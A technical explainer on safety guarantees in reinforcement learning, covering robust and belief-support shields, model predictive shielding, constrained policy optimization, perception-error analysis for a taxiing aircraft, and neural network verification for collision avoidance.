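Suppose an engineer estimates how often the ledge robot slips from 1,000 trial moves. If the true probability of a slip is 0.001 per move, the chance of seeing no slips is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case the usual point estimate, slips divided by moves, is zero. No move along the ledge can then lead to a fall in the environment model, so the shield certifies the one-row ledge as safe forever, even though the true risk of a fall over 1,000 steps is about 63%.

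An interval estimate avoids this mistake. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the values of p that the data do not make implausible, with an error probability of at most 2.5% at each end. After N moves without a slip, its upper end is

1 − 0.025^(1/N)

which is about 0.0037 for N = 1,000. A designer who assumes this value gets a risk of up to about 1.4% for 1,000 steps on the two-row ledge, from the bound p²T. The true risk is 0.1%. On the one-row ledge the risk could be as high as 97.5%, so the shield rejects that patrol.

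A robust MDP gives a set of possible values for the transition probabilities in an environment model, such as an interval for each, and safety is computed for the worst values in the set. If the set contains the true probabilities, a shield that meets its safety threshold for the worst values also meets it in the real environment.

Such a guarantee involves two separate probabilities. The first bounds the risk of a violation during a run. The second is the confidence that the intervals estimated from the data are correct. If the sample happens to be unrepresentative, the shield may be wrong on every run.

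The stated confidence must also cover all the intervals together. If the robot may slip more easily in some cells than in others, the engineer has to test each cell separately. For 95% joint confidence in 100 intervals, the standard method sets the confidence of each at 99.95%. The upper end of each interval after 1,000 moves without a slip then rises from 0.0037 to 0.0083, and the bound on the two-row risk rises from 1.4% to 6.8%.

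### Four shields on the same tasks

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their robust shields in three environments, with two variants of each. In the first, an agent fills a data buffer for streaming and must limit its use of a fast mode. The second is the grid world with bombs, where a move goes wrong with probability 0.1. In the third, a version of Pacman, the agent collects coins and avoids a ghost that moves partly at random. The Pacman shield ignores the coins, which leaves 4,624 states. Tracking them would add up to 2^28 possible coin patterns for each arrangement of agent and ghost.

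They compared four shields:

- One used the true transition probabilities.
- Another treated point estimates as if they were the true probabilities.
- A robust shield used interval estimates and a correct list of the possible transitions.
- A second robust shield used interval estimates but had to learn from data which transitions were possible.

The experimenters drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, and set the overall confidence of the robust shields at 95%. The point-estimate shield frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, although it often earned high rewards, as in Pacman. Both robust shields met the required level wherever they could be built.

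The robust shields reduced the reward. With few samples, the opponent could choose very unfavourable probabilities, so the shields blocked many actions that were safe enough. In the Pacman variant with slippery moves, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. With more samples, the intervals narrowed and the rewards approached those of the shield with the true probabilities.

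The measured safety rates are coarse because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and the team averaged over three training runs. A policy that is safe in 95% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. Such a test can detect a badly unsafe shield, but the proof is the main evidence for the robust shields.

The samples also came from a simulator that could start in any state. In the grid world, taking 20,000 samples for each of five actions in 225 cells requires 22.5 million trial moves, many of them next to a bomb. This is easy in simulation, but a simulator's probabilities can differ from the real ones, and the intervals do not account for that error.

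### Transitions that nobody has seen

An interval estimate never excludes a transition, however many samples there are. After 1,000 moves without a slip, the interval for p runs from 0 to 0.0037. The same interval applies to any other event that did not occur in the trial, including a fall straight from the inner row. If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the opponent may send the robot from the inner row directly to "fallen" with probability 0.0037 per step. The second row then gives no protection in the proof, and the bound on the risk over 1,000 steps returns to 97.5%.

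A learning algorithm can rule out unseen transitions in two ways. It can start from a known list of possible transitions, or it can assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. Under that assumption, if the lower ends of the probability intervals for the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, less than p_min remains, which is too little for an unseen next state.

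With p_min = 0.001, the engineer needs about 3,700 successful moves in a row to exclude a slip. With p_min = 0.01, about 370 are enough, but this assumption is false on the ledge, where slips have probability 0.001. A trial of 370 moves there contains no slip 69% of the time, and the shield then treats slipping as impossible. The engineer cannot tell from the data which p_min is right, and has to choose it from knowledge of wheels and surfaces.

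Sure safety depends only on which transitions are possible, and a finite sample cannot show that a transition is impossible. An agent that learns its environment model from data alone can therefore get a bounded-risk guarantee at best.

### Collecting the data safely

The agent needs data about dangerous actions before a shield can block them. Goodall and Belardinelli give a sufficient number of visits for one mode of their method, which estimates the probabilities during learning. Each action in each state needs a number of visits proportional to

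(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

where H is the number of steps within which danger must show itself, ε′ the permitted error in the risk, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the permitted chance of being wrong. For H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and 225 states, the first two factors alone come to 225 million. The method needed far less experience in the experiments, but the formal guarantee begins only after these visits, and they include visits to the dangerous actions. Only the mode with known probabilities has a guarantee from the start of training.

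Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, start from a control already known to be safe and try a new one only if data from similar controls imply, with high confidence, that it is safe enough. Their method requires that small changes in the control have small effects, that the designer knows a limit on how sharply the effects can change, and that the system can return to its starting conditions. In one of their figures, controls whose paths stay safe without disturbances produce unsafe paths once there is turbulence, which is why the method has to learn the noise as well.

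Their definition of safety requires that at each moment the system is in the safe region with high probability, but it does not limit the probability of ever leaving. The probability of having left by a given time can be twice the probability of being outside at that time, as it is for the Brownian motion that starts at 1.

Other methods use no model and estimate the risk of a finished policy from sampled runs. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation this way. They assume that the runs sampled in training are representative of those after deployment, and call this assumption trivial. The assumption is strong for a robot that leaves the laboratory, because a wet floor changes the distribution of runs even when the policy stays the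 same.

### Model predictive shielding

Computing a safe region in advance quickly becomes impractical for machines with many continuous state variables. Model predictive shielding, which Osbert Bastani developed for systems with known, deterministic dynamics, instead checks one escape route at a time. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) describe and extend this line of work in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*.

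The method needs a backup policy and a small invariant set in which that policy can keep the system forever. Before each step, the shield simulates the agent's proposed action followed by N steps of the backup policy. If the simulated path stays safe and reaches the invariant set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

For the robot with momentum, the backup policy is to brake, and the invariant set consists of the states with speed 0. Suppose the robot is in cell 5 at speed 2 and the proposed action is to keep that speed. In the simulation, it moves to cell 7, then to cell 8 at speed 1, and then stops in cell 8, so the shield permits the action.

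The proof is again by induction. After a permitted action, the robot is exactly where the simulation predicted, so it can still follow the rest of the simulated path as an escape route. This step fails with noise because the simulated path is only one of many the robot might follow.

Bastani, Li and Xu published a statistical version in 2021. It simulates many random paths from a known stochastic model and permits the action if enough of them lead back to safety. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that this scales poorly when the required level of safety is high. For example, to show with 95% confidence that the risk of one decision is below 0.001%, the shield needs about 300,000 simulated paths without a failure, and it has to repeat this at every step.

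Goodall and Belardinelli replace both the known model and the sampling with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function from data and expresses its uncertainty about each prediction as a bell curve, which is narrow near the data and wide far from them. The shield predicts the state after the proposed action and after each step of the backup policy, and draws an ellipsoid around each prediction that should contain the true state with high probability. It permits the action if all the ellipsoids lie inside the safe set and the last one lies inside the invariant set. The ellipsoids are large in regions that the agent has hardly explored, so the shield permits fewer actions there.

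The method still requires the designer to supply a linear backup policy and its invariant set, and to know a limit on the disturbances. The Gaussian process must be well calibrated, so that its errors are no larger than it predicts. The true distribution of the state must also stay close enough to a bell curve that the differences do not matter. The sensor noise in the model is Gaussian and therefore unbounded, which raises the problem of noise that can drive the system to any state. The backup policy must keep the system in the invariant set even when the sensor readings are very wrong, which is hard to guarantee unless the machine's controls are limited.

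Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows results for five of these tasks at the end of training. The other two methods, CPO and PPO-Lag, use no shield and limit the average amount of unsafe behaviour.

| Task | Shield: safe runs, reward | CPO: safe runs, reward | PPO-Lag: safe runs, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving | 100%, 30.7 | 98.0%, 152.0 | 81.1%, 171.0 |
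| Drive up a hill | 100%, 91.3 | 99.5%, −30.4 | 88.4%, 73.2 |
| Pass an obstacle | 100%, 22.9 | 93.9%, 15.3 | 0%, 34.2 |
| Keep to a speed limit | 100%, 23.0 | 97.4%, 22.9 | 0%, 22.9 |
| Hopping robot | 100%, 1000 | 97.6%, 1005 | 0%, 624 |

The shield was safe in all ten tasks by the end of training, but violations occurred early on, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated. The comparison is uneven because the shield starts with a backup policy and the other two methods do not. Bastani's original method was safe throughout, but it can't handle noise, so the team tested it without disturbances or sensor noise.

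A safety guarantee can hold while the agent achieves little, as happened with the hopping robot. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted, and the robot stayed upright because the backup policy was good at standing still. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the small invariant set, and finding larger ones for such machines remains an open problem.

### A proof that keeps the deterministic assumption

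*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, a method that enlarges the region in which the agent may act by learning a better backup policy. In the first phase, reinforcement learning trains the backup policy to return quickly and safely to a small invariant set. In the second, the agent learns its task with an extra output layer that replaces each proposed control with the nearest one that still lets the backup policy return safely to that set.

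The team tested PS2-RL on two tasks whose target paths deliberately leave the safe set. A simulated vehicle was meant to follow a winding line that went beyond the edge of its lane, and a simulated drone was meant to fly a loop whose top lay half a metre above a ceiling. In 10,000 episodes per task, PS2-RL never violated a limit, and it followed the path more closely than the other methods that were always safe. When the team removed the extra layer from the drone's trained policy, no episode was safe.

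Yun and colleagues state that their guarantee requires a deterministic model of the dynamics or a differentiable simulator, and they leave uncertain dynamics to future work. The layer keeps one simulated escape route open, and the proof assumes that the real system will follow it. The perfect score therefore supports the theorem under the conditions it was proved under, but doesn't show how a gust of wind would affect the drone.

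Implementation details matter even without noise. In a test where the controller could change its command only at fixed intervals, the version of model predictive shielding in the same comparison was safe in 97.8% of the lane-keeping episodes. A standard learning method with a high penalty for violations was safe in all of them, despite having no safety proof, but its sideways error was about twice that of PS2-RL.

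### Limits on average cost

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017, needs neither a shield nor an environment model. It treats the task as a constrained MDP, in which every step has a cost as well as a reward. The aim is to maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost J_C at or below a limit d. The total is discounted, as is usual in reinforcement learning, so a cost t steps later counts γ^t as much, with γ slightly below 1.

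CPO improves its policy in small steps. Each update looks for a better policy within a distance δ of the old one, and predicts the new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, so the prediction has an error. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on it:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_C measures how much the new choice of actions changes the expected cost in the state where this change is largest. The theorem holds in stochastic environments because it concerns averages. Its weakness is the size of the error term. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the term is about 1,400 times ε_C. Even if ε_C is only 0.05, the term is about 70, so with a cost limit of 25 the theorem allows an expected cost of up to about 95.

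The proof also assumes that the update is solved exactly, using exact values for the old policy's cost, each action's effect on future cost, and the distance between the policies. In practice, the algorithm estimates these values from sampled runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplified update, which uses a linear approximation of the cost and a quadratic approximation of the distance. The algorithm then tries smaller steps until the result passes a check, but the check uses approximations too. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) accordingly describes the guarantee as holding under standard approximations.

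When Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the Safety Gym benchmark in 2019, they reported that CPO, which Achiam had helped to invent, failed to keep to the cost limit in nearly all of its environments. They attributed this to approximation errors. Simpler Lagrangian methods such as PPO-Lag kept closer to the limit in their tests. Lagrangian methods add the cost to the objective as a penalty and raise the penalty while the cost is too high, so the policy can break the limit while the penalty is still adjusting.

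Recent results on the successor benchmark, Safety Gymnasium, are mixed. CPO is still a standard baseline, for instance in *CSPO* (2026), which covers nine tasks. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit on four tasks. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most of the algorithms it tested struggled to stay safe consistently, because learning becomes unstable near the limit.

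Newer methods do better. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of episodes broke the constraint on two tasks, with rewards close to the best of the older methods. In Yun and colleagues' tests, CPO was safe in 64% of the lane-keeping episodes and 70% of the drone flights, much worse than in the comparison with the Gaussian process shield. A good result on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another.

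### How an average permits rare disasters

An agent can keep to a limit on average cost and still occasionally cause a disaster. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode. One policy has a cost of 25 in every episode, perhaps from brushing against soft obstacles. Another has no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 2,500 in the other. Both average 25, so both satisfy the constraint. If the second policy earns slightly more reward, the algorithm selects it.

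The averaging is only part of the problem, because the result also depends on what the designer counts as a cost. Suppose the only cost is 1, incurred when the robot first falls, and there is no discounting. The expected cost then equals the probability of a fall, so a limit of 0.01 is a bounded-risk guarantee of 99%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this equivalence in one of their proofs. A cost limit defined this way allows the same risk of a fall as a probabilistic shield with the same threshold. The shield's advantage is that it enforces the limit during learning, while CPO only approaches it.

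Discounting breaks the equivalence because it gives late accidents very little weight. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a fall at the start. On the one-row ledge with p = 0.001, the expected discounted cost of a fall is only about 0.09. A robot that patrols there forever would therefore satisfy a cost limit of 0.1, although it is certain to fall eventually. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this problem by giving every violation the same cost, whenever it happens.

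## Safety when the agent cannot see the whole state

A shield looks up the agent's current state and returns the actions that are safe there, so it works only if the agent knows which state it is in. If two states look alike, the agent has to act the same way in both, even when the safe actions differ.

On the two-row ledge, a robot that steps back towards the wall after each slip falls within 1,000 steps with probability 0.1%. Suppose instead that the robot cannot tell the rows apart, and so never steps back. Its first slip takes it to the outer row and its second takes it over the edge. The probability of at least two slips in 1,000 steps is

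1 − 0.999^1000 − 1000 × 0.001 × 0.999^999 ≈ 26%

The robot can recover most of this loss without any new sensor. If it steps towards the wall on every tenth move, it returns to the inner row after a slip, and if it is already there, the wall stops it. It then falls only if it slips twice with no successful step towards the wall in between. There are 55 such pairs of slips for every ten moves, each with probability p², so the risk over 1,000 steps is about 0.55%, and the robot loses a tenth of its speed. Stepping towards the wall on every second move would lower the risk to 0.15% but halve the robot's speed.

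A deterministic model hides this problem because an agent that knows where it starts can work out its present state from its own actions. On the one-row ledge, a blind robot that starts in cell 1 and moves east nine times is in cell 10, where it can turn north. If the wheels sometimes spin in place, the robot can no longer rely on counting its moves and needs a sensor to tell where it is.

### Tracking the possible states

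A belief is a probability distribution over the states, given everything the agent has done and observed. After five moves, the blind robot on the two-row ledge assigns a probability of about 0.5% to being in the outer row. To update a belief, the agent needs the probabilities of all transitions and observations.

The belief support is the set of states with positive probability, in other words those that the agent cannot rule out. Tracking it takes much less knowledge, and it is enough to build a shield:

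1. The first support contains every possible starting state.
2. Suppose the agent has support B, takes action a and observes z. The new support is B′ = {s′ : P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0}, where O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′.
3. Each support becomes a single state of a new environment model. This model is fully visible, because the agent can always compute its own support. A support is bad if it contains an unsafe state.
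4. The algorithm runs the same deletion on this model as for an ordinary shield, starting with the bad supports. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent among the remaining supports, whatever it observes next.

On the one-row ledge, the robot's wheels sometimes spin and leave it where it was. After nine moves east from cell 1, the support is {1, …, 10}, and the shield blocks another move east because the robot may be at the corner. A sensor that detects only the corner is enough to fix this. If it detects nothing, the support shrinks to {1, …, 9} and the robot may continue east. If it detects the corner, the support is {10} and the robot turns north. The robot gets round the corner safely without knowing which of the first nine cells it was in along the way.

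Comparing the safe actions of the states in the present support would not be enough, because they may have none in common. For example, a car may be unable to tell, as a train approaches, whether it is just before a level crossing or already on the tracks. Before the crossing it must stay put, and on the tracks it must drive on, so no action is safe in both places. A shield designed for a car that can see where it is would let it get into this situation, because each place has a safe action of its own. The algorithm deletes this support and blocks the actions that lead to it.

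The shield only needs to track the support of the agent's belief, which is the set of states the agent could be in, and not how likely each state is. According to *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), if the agent can reach a goal with probability 1 and avoid all bad states from one belief, it can do so from any other belief with the same support.

For the same reason, belief supports cannot measure risk. Suppose a robot is equally likely to start on either of two ledges that look the same. One ledge is solid, and the other gives way with probability 0.01 at each step. The robot stays safe forever with probability 1/2. But until it falls, its support contains both ledges, so the model built from supports includes a possible fall at every step and makes a fall look certain. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) give an example of this form in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable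 Markov Decision Processes*.

### Which questions have an algorithm

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a suitable policy exists, when there is no limit on the number of steps.

| Question | State fully visible | State partly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent stay safe with probability 1? | Polynomial time | Exponential time |
| Can it reach a goal with probability 1? | Polynomial time | Exponential time |
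| Can it do either with a probability above a given limit? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |

The computation can take exponential time because there are so many supports, which are the sets of states the agent might be in. A model with n states has up to 2^n − 1 supports, or about a million for 20 ledge cells and a trillion for 40. Observations often rule out most of them, so practical tools do much better. But Chatterjee and colleagues proved that every algorithm for reaching a goal with probability 1 takes exponential time in the worst case. The policy may also need exponential memory, whereas in a fully visible MDP it can depend on the present state alone.

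The undecidability result for POMDPs that Madani, Hanks and Condon published in 1999 means that no program can answer the bounded-risk question correctly for every POMDP and every limit. Even approximating the best probability of reaching a goal is undecidable, according to *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015). *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) points out that considering only policies with finite memory does not help. But for a special class of POMDPs, in which observations sometimes reveal the exact state, it gives an exponential-time method for computing the best probability that the agent will at some point know it has reached its target.

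Engineers can calculate the risk of a single policy with finite memory, such as the robot's policy of stepping back every tenth move, but they have no general method for determining whether some policy meets the limit. A fixed horizon makes the question decidable because the agent can then have only finitely many histories, but there may be too many to examine. With two possible observations per step, 1,000 steps allow about 10^301 sequences.

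So the strict guarantee, that nothing bad can ever happen, is the easiest to preserve when some information is hidden. In the ledge example with slips, however, even a robot with perfect sight cannot guarantee this.

### Learning behind a belief-support shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues tested belief-support shields on six grid tasks with 37 to 5,976 states. In the smallest, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each move takes it. It observes only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. In another, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery must cross a grid without running out of energy. In others, the agent must avoid or catch robots that it can see only when they are close.

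The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks. The agents learned with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, for 5,000 episodes.

| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The shield also sped up learning. In the maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield. With the shield, it survived and reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it learned early that the exit brings a reward. Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the belief support but no shield. This helped them learn but did not keep them safe, because an agent can know which states it may be in without knowing where its actions lead.

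Safety can reduce the reward when time is short. The rover's shield sends it back to recharge whenever it might run out of energy, and the rover may need several attempts to get across. In very short episodes, an unshielded rover that took the risk did better.

The shield needs a list, made in advance, of the possible transitions and the observations that can occur in each state. If the specification only forbids bad states, the list may include transitions that never happen, which makes the shield more cautious. If the agent must also reach a goal, the list of transitions has to be exact, because otherwise the only listed route to the goal might use a transition that does not exist. Carr and colleagues gave their shields correct lists, so the zeros in the table confirm the theorem but do not show what happens when a list has gaps.

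Computing such a shield soon requires too much computation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore splits the environment model into parts and computes a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all these shields permit it. Each part includes the states just across its border, so its shield also blocks dangerous moves out of that part.

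The number of states alone is a poor predictor of how long a shield takes to compute. Computing a single shield took 25 minutes for a chase with 10,368 states, but exceeded the time limit of about 28 hours for a maze with only 401. Nearly all cells of the maze look alike to the agent, so it can rule out very few of them as its location. Splitting the maze into parts reduced the computation time to 27 minutes.

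The paper states that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but the largest task with a listed size has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the chase. Agents with the combined shields committed no violations. The team chose the parts by hand for each task and left automating that choice to future work.

### Observations that arrive late

Even a perfect sensor reports a past state, because measuring and transmitting take time. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano et al., 2023) builds shields for a known maximum delay. The shield stores the last observed state and the actions sent since, and uses them to compute every state the system may have reached. This set amounts to a belief support based on one old observation. In a deterministic environment it would have only one member, so the delay would do no harm.

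In one test, a simulated car approached a pedestrian who could move 1 metre in each half-second step. With a delay of three steps, the shield had to allow for a pedestrian up to 3 metres from the observed position, so the car braked earlier. In a grid world, a robot collected treasure while a child chased it. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the shield's interventions rose from 90.9 to 122.0 per 2,000 steps.

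The car never violated the specification, but it occasionally reached a state where the shield permitted no action. This happened because the shield's environment model used coarse steps of distance and speed, while the simulated car moved continuously. Cano Córdoba and colleagues had deliberately made the model pessimistic about acceleration and braking, which left some margin for such errors.

### When a neural network estimates the state

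If the agent uses a camera, the list of possible observations would contain every image it might see from each position. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) consider such a list infeasible for an aircraft on a taxiway. In practice, a neural network estimates the state from the image, and the controller acts as if the estimate were the state. A safety proof for the controller applies to the whole system only if the estimates are accurate enough.

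Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The team ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted each kind of mistake. The network chose the right one of five distance classes for 62% of the images and the right one of three heading classes for 70%. The team then replaced the camera and network with estimates that were randomly wrong at the measured rates, and used a probabilistic model checker to compute the risk for the complete system.

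The published error rates and control rules are also enough to calculate a risk by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. With perfect perception, the controller in this environment model keeps it there forever, so the risk is zero. With TaxiNet's error rates, the controller turns right by mistake with probability 26.6%, mostly because the network misclassifies the heading as left. Once the aircraft is heading right, the controller turns right again with probability 3.7%, and the heading exceeds the permitted 35 degrees. The risk of this failure within two steps is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

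Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that rejects an image if the network's internal values match a pattern associated with large errors. The camera then takes another image, and the system aborts after too many rejections. About 82% of the images passed. When the two-step risk is calculated with the error rates for these images, it falls to about 0.4%.

Both figures are reliable only if the images in operation resemble the test images and errors at successive steps are independent. Low sun could easily cause the same misreading twice in a row. If a second mistaken right turn always followed the first, the two-step risk without the guard would be about 27% instead of 1%.

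*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) models TaxiNet's mistakes as nondeterminism instead of using error rates, so its estimates may be arbitrarily wrong. Safety cannot be proved under this assumption, because two wrong estimates are enough to turn the aircraft too far. The analysis must therefore identify the conditions the estimates have to meet for the system to be safe.

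Scarbro and colleagues have the network return a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. They size these sets using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled images to make a set contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. In a simulated taxiing task with 15 states, this generally led to fewer failures than a shield that relied on a single estimate. When the team chose a probability of 99% or higher, the sets often became so large that no action was acceptable in every state, and the aircraft got stuck.

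Scarbro and colleagues prove only one bound for a whole run, and it requires perfect perception. If the shield permits only actions with a risk of at most λ, and the agent never gets stuck, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n, as on the one-row ledge. Even for λ = 0.1, the strictest value in their experiments, the bound is 96% over 30 steps. They leave a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the shield changes where the aircraft goes, and therefore which images it sees, while the 95% applies to images like those used to set the size of the sets.

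Another approach replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images from the state. Katz and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft in 2022. A verifier can then check the closed loop for every image the generator can produce. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett applied the idea to a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an existing generator of greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found unsafe runs from the other 3,464. An earlier verifier had left 3,868 cells undecided.

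For colour images, the team trained its own generator, whose inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. The team proved 4,677 cells safe and found unsafe runs from 3,498. Another 1,825 were undecided, almost all because the team had not yet analysed them. To make the computation manageable, the team also replaced the network that reads the distance from the image with a simpler one, whose errors were more than twice as large.

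These proofs establish sure safety for the generated images. They allow conditions to change in any way within their stated ranges from one step to the next, so they need neither error rates nor independence. Whether the proofs apply to real images depends on how closely the generated images resemble them, which no theorem covers. Akinwande and colleagues measured this resemblance on simulated camera images, with a score of 1 for identical images. Their colour generator scored 0.823, and their greyscale generator, for which they settled all 10,000 cells, scored 0.449.

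## Model checking of neural policies

The proofs for the simulated car covered its motion from its starting position until it stopped or hit the obstacle. Most proofs about neural networks cover much less. Marzari and colleagues' survey distinguishes step-wise from multi-step verification. Step-wise verification examines only the network, checking whether any input in a given region can lead it to choose a bad action. Multi-step verification checks whether the policy and its environment together can reach a bad state, so it also requires a model of the environment.

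One example is a robot that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the network must not choose "forward". The input region contains the lidar reading for that situation and every reading within the sensor noise of it. A step-wise proof shows that "forward" never gets the highest score in this region, but the robot might still hit the obstacle while turning.

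### Checking one decision

A tiny example network from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is enough to show the two main methods. It has one input x and two ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. One ReLU receives x, the other receives −x, and the output is their sum, |x|. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and any output above 1.5 is bad.

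A satisfiability-based method searches for an input that produces a bad output. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the method has chosen one of these cases for each ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which a standard algorithm can solve. The two ReLUs give four combinations, and none allows an output above 1.5, so the network is safe in this region. If one did, the solution would be a concrete input on which the network fails.

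Bound propagation calculates a range for each value in the network. Each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range includes bad values, although the true output never exceeds 1, because the calculation ignores that the two ReLUs cannot both output 1. Splitting the input region at zero fixes this. The first ReLU outputs 0 when x is below zero, and the second outputs 0 when x is above zero, so the output is at most 1 in each half and the proof is complete. Large networks may need an enormous number of such splits.

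Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Their tool, Reluplex, avoids checking most of them by letting a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and then repairing them. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs, and often needed to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs.

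### What Reluplex proved about aircraft

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for some certified aircraft computers, and then tried 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes as input the distance to the intruder (the other aircraft), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn.

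Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these prototype networks. The table shows seven. The other three, each checked on a single network, all held.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
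| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Out of time for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network |

The team judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The last failure was a real discrepancy with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. Reluplex works with rounded numbers, so even these proofs are not strictly sound.

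None of the ten properties guarantees that two aircraft stay apart, and Katz and colleagues left that question to future work. Julian and Kochenderfer, who had both worked on Reluplex, call such properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019).

### Following the aircraft through the encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer built their own systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, because some of the ACAS X systems were unfinished and not public. Their results therefore don't apply directly to the 45 networks. VerticalCAS tells a pilot to climb or descend. A near collision means the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

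1. They divided the possible encounters into 653,600 cells, according to the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft are close horizontally.
2. For each cell and each previous advisory, a step-wise verifier found every advisory that the networks could give somewhere in the cell. This took 52.5 million queries and about 5.5 hours of processor time.
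3. Starting from the cells where an encounter can begin, they calculated where each possible advisory could take the aircraft within one second, and marked every cell that this region touched.
4. They repeated the third step until they had marked a near collision or the set of marked cells stopped changing. In the second case the marked cells form an invariant, and the aircraft stay apart for all time.

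The designers of such a system use an MDP with random accelerations. In VerticalCAS, a pilot's response has its average strength with probability 0.5 and each extreme with probability 0.25. The advice balances the risk of a near collision against needless alarms, so it accepts some risk. A proof of sure safety must rule out every possible near collision, however improbable. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore expected the proof to fail with the MDP's acceleration ranges, so they began with narrower ones and widened them until it failed.

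| Vertical acceleration, in ft/s² | Design MDP | Widest proof |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot without an advisory | up to 10.7 either way | up to 8 either way |
| Pilot told to climb at 1,500 ft/min | 8.3 to 16.2 | 7.2 to 17.2 |
| Intruder | up to about 4 either way | none, level flight |

For a pilot who follows the advice, the proof covers more than the MDP does. Its main restriction is that the intruder may not climb or descend. In the widest proof, the guaranteed vertical separation when the aircraft come close horizontally was 101 feet, only one foot above the limit. The proof failed with slightly wider ranges, possibly because the cells were too coarse.

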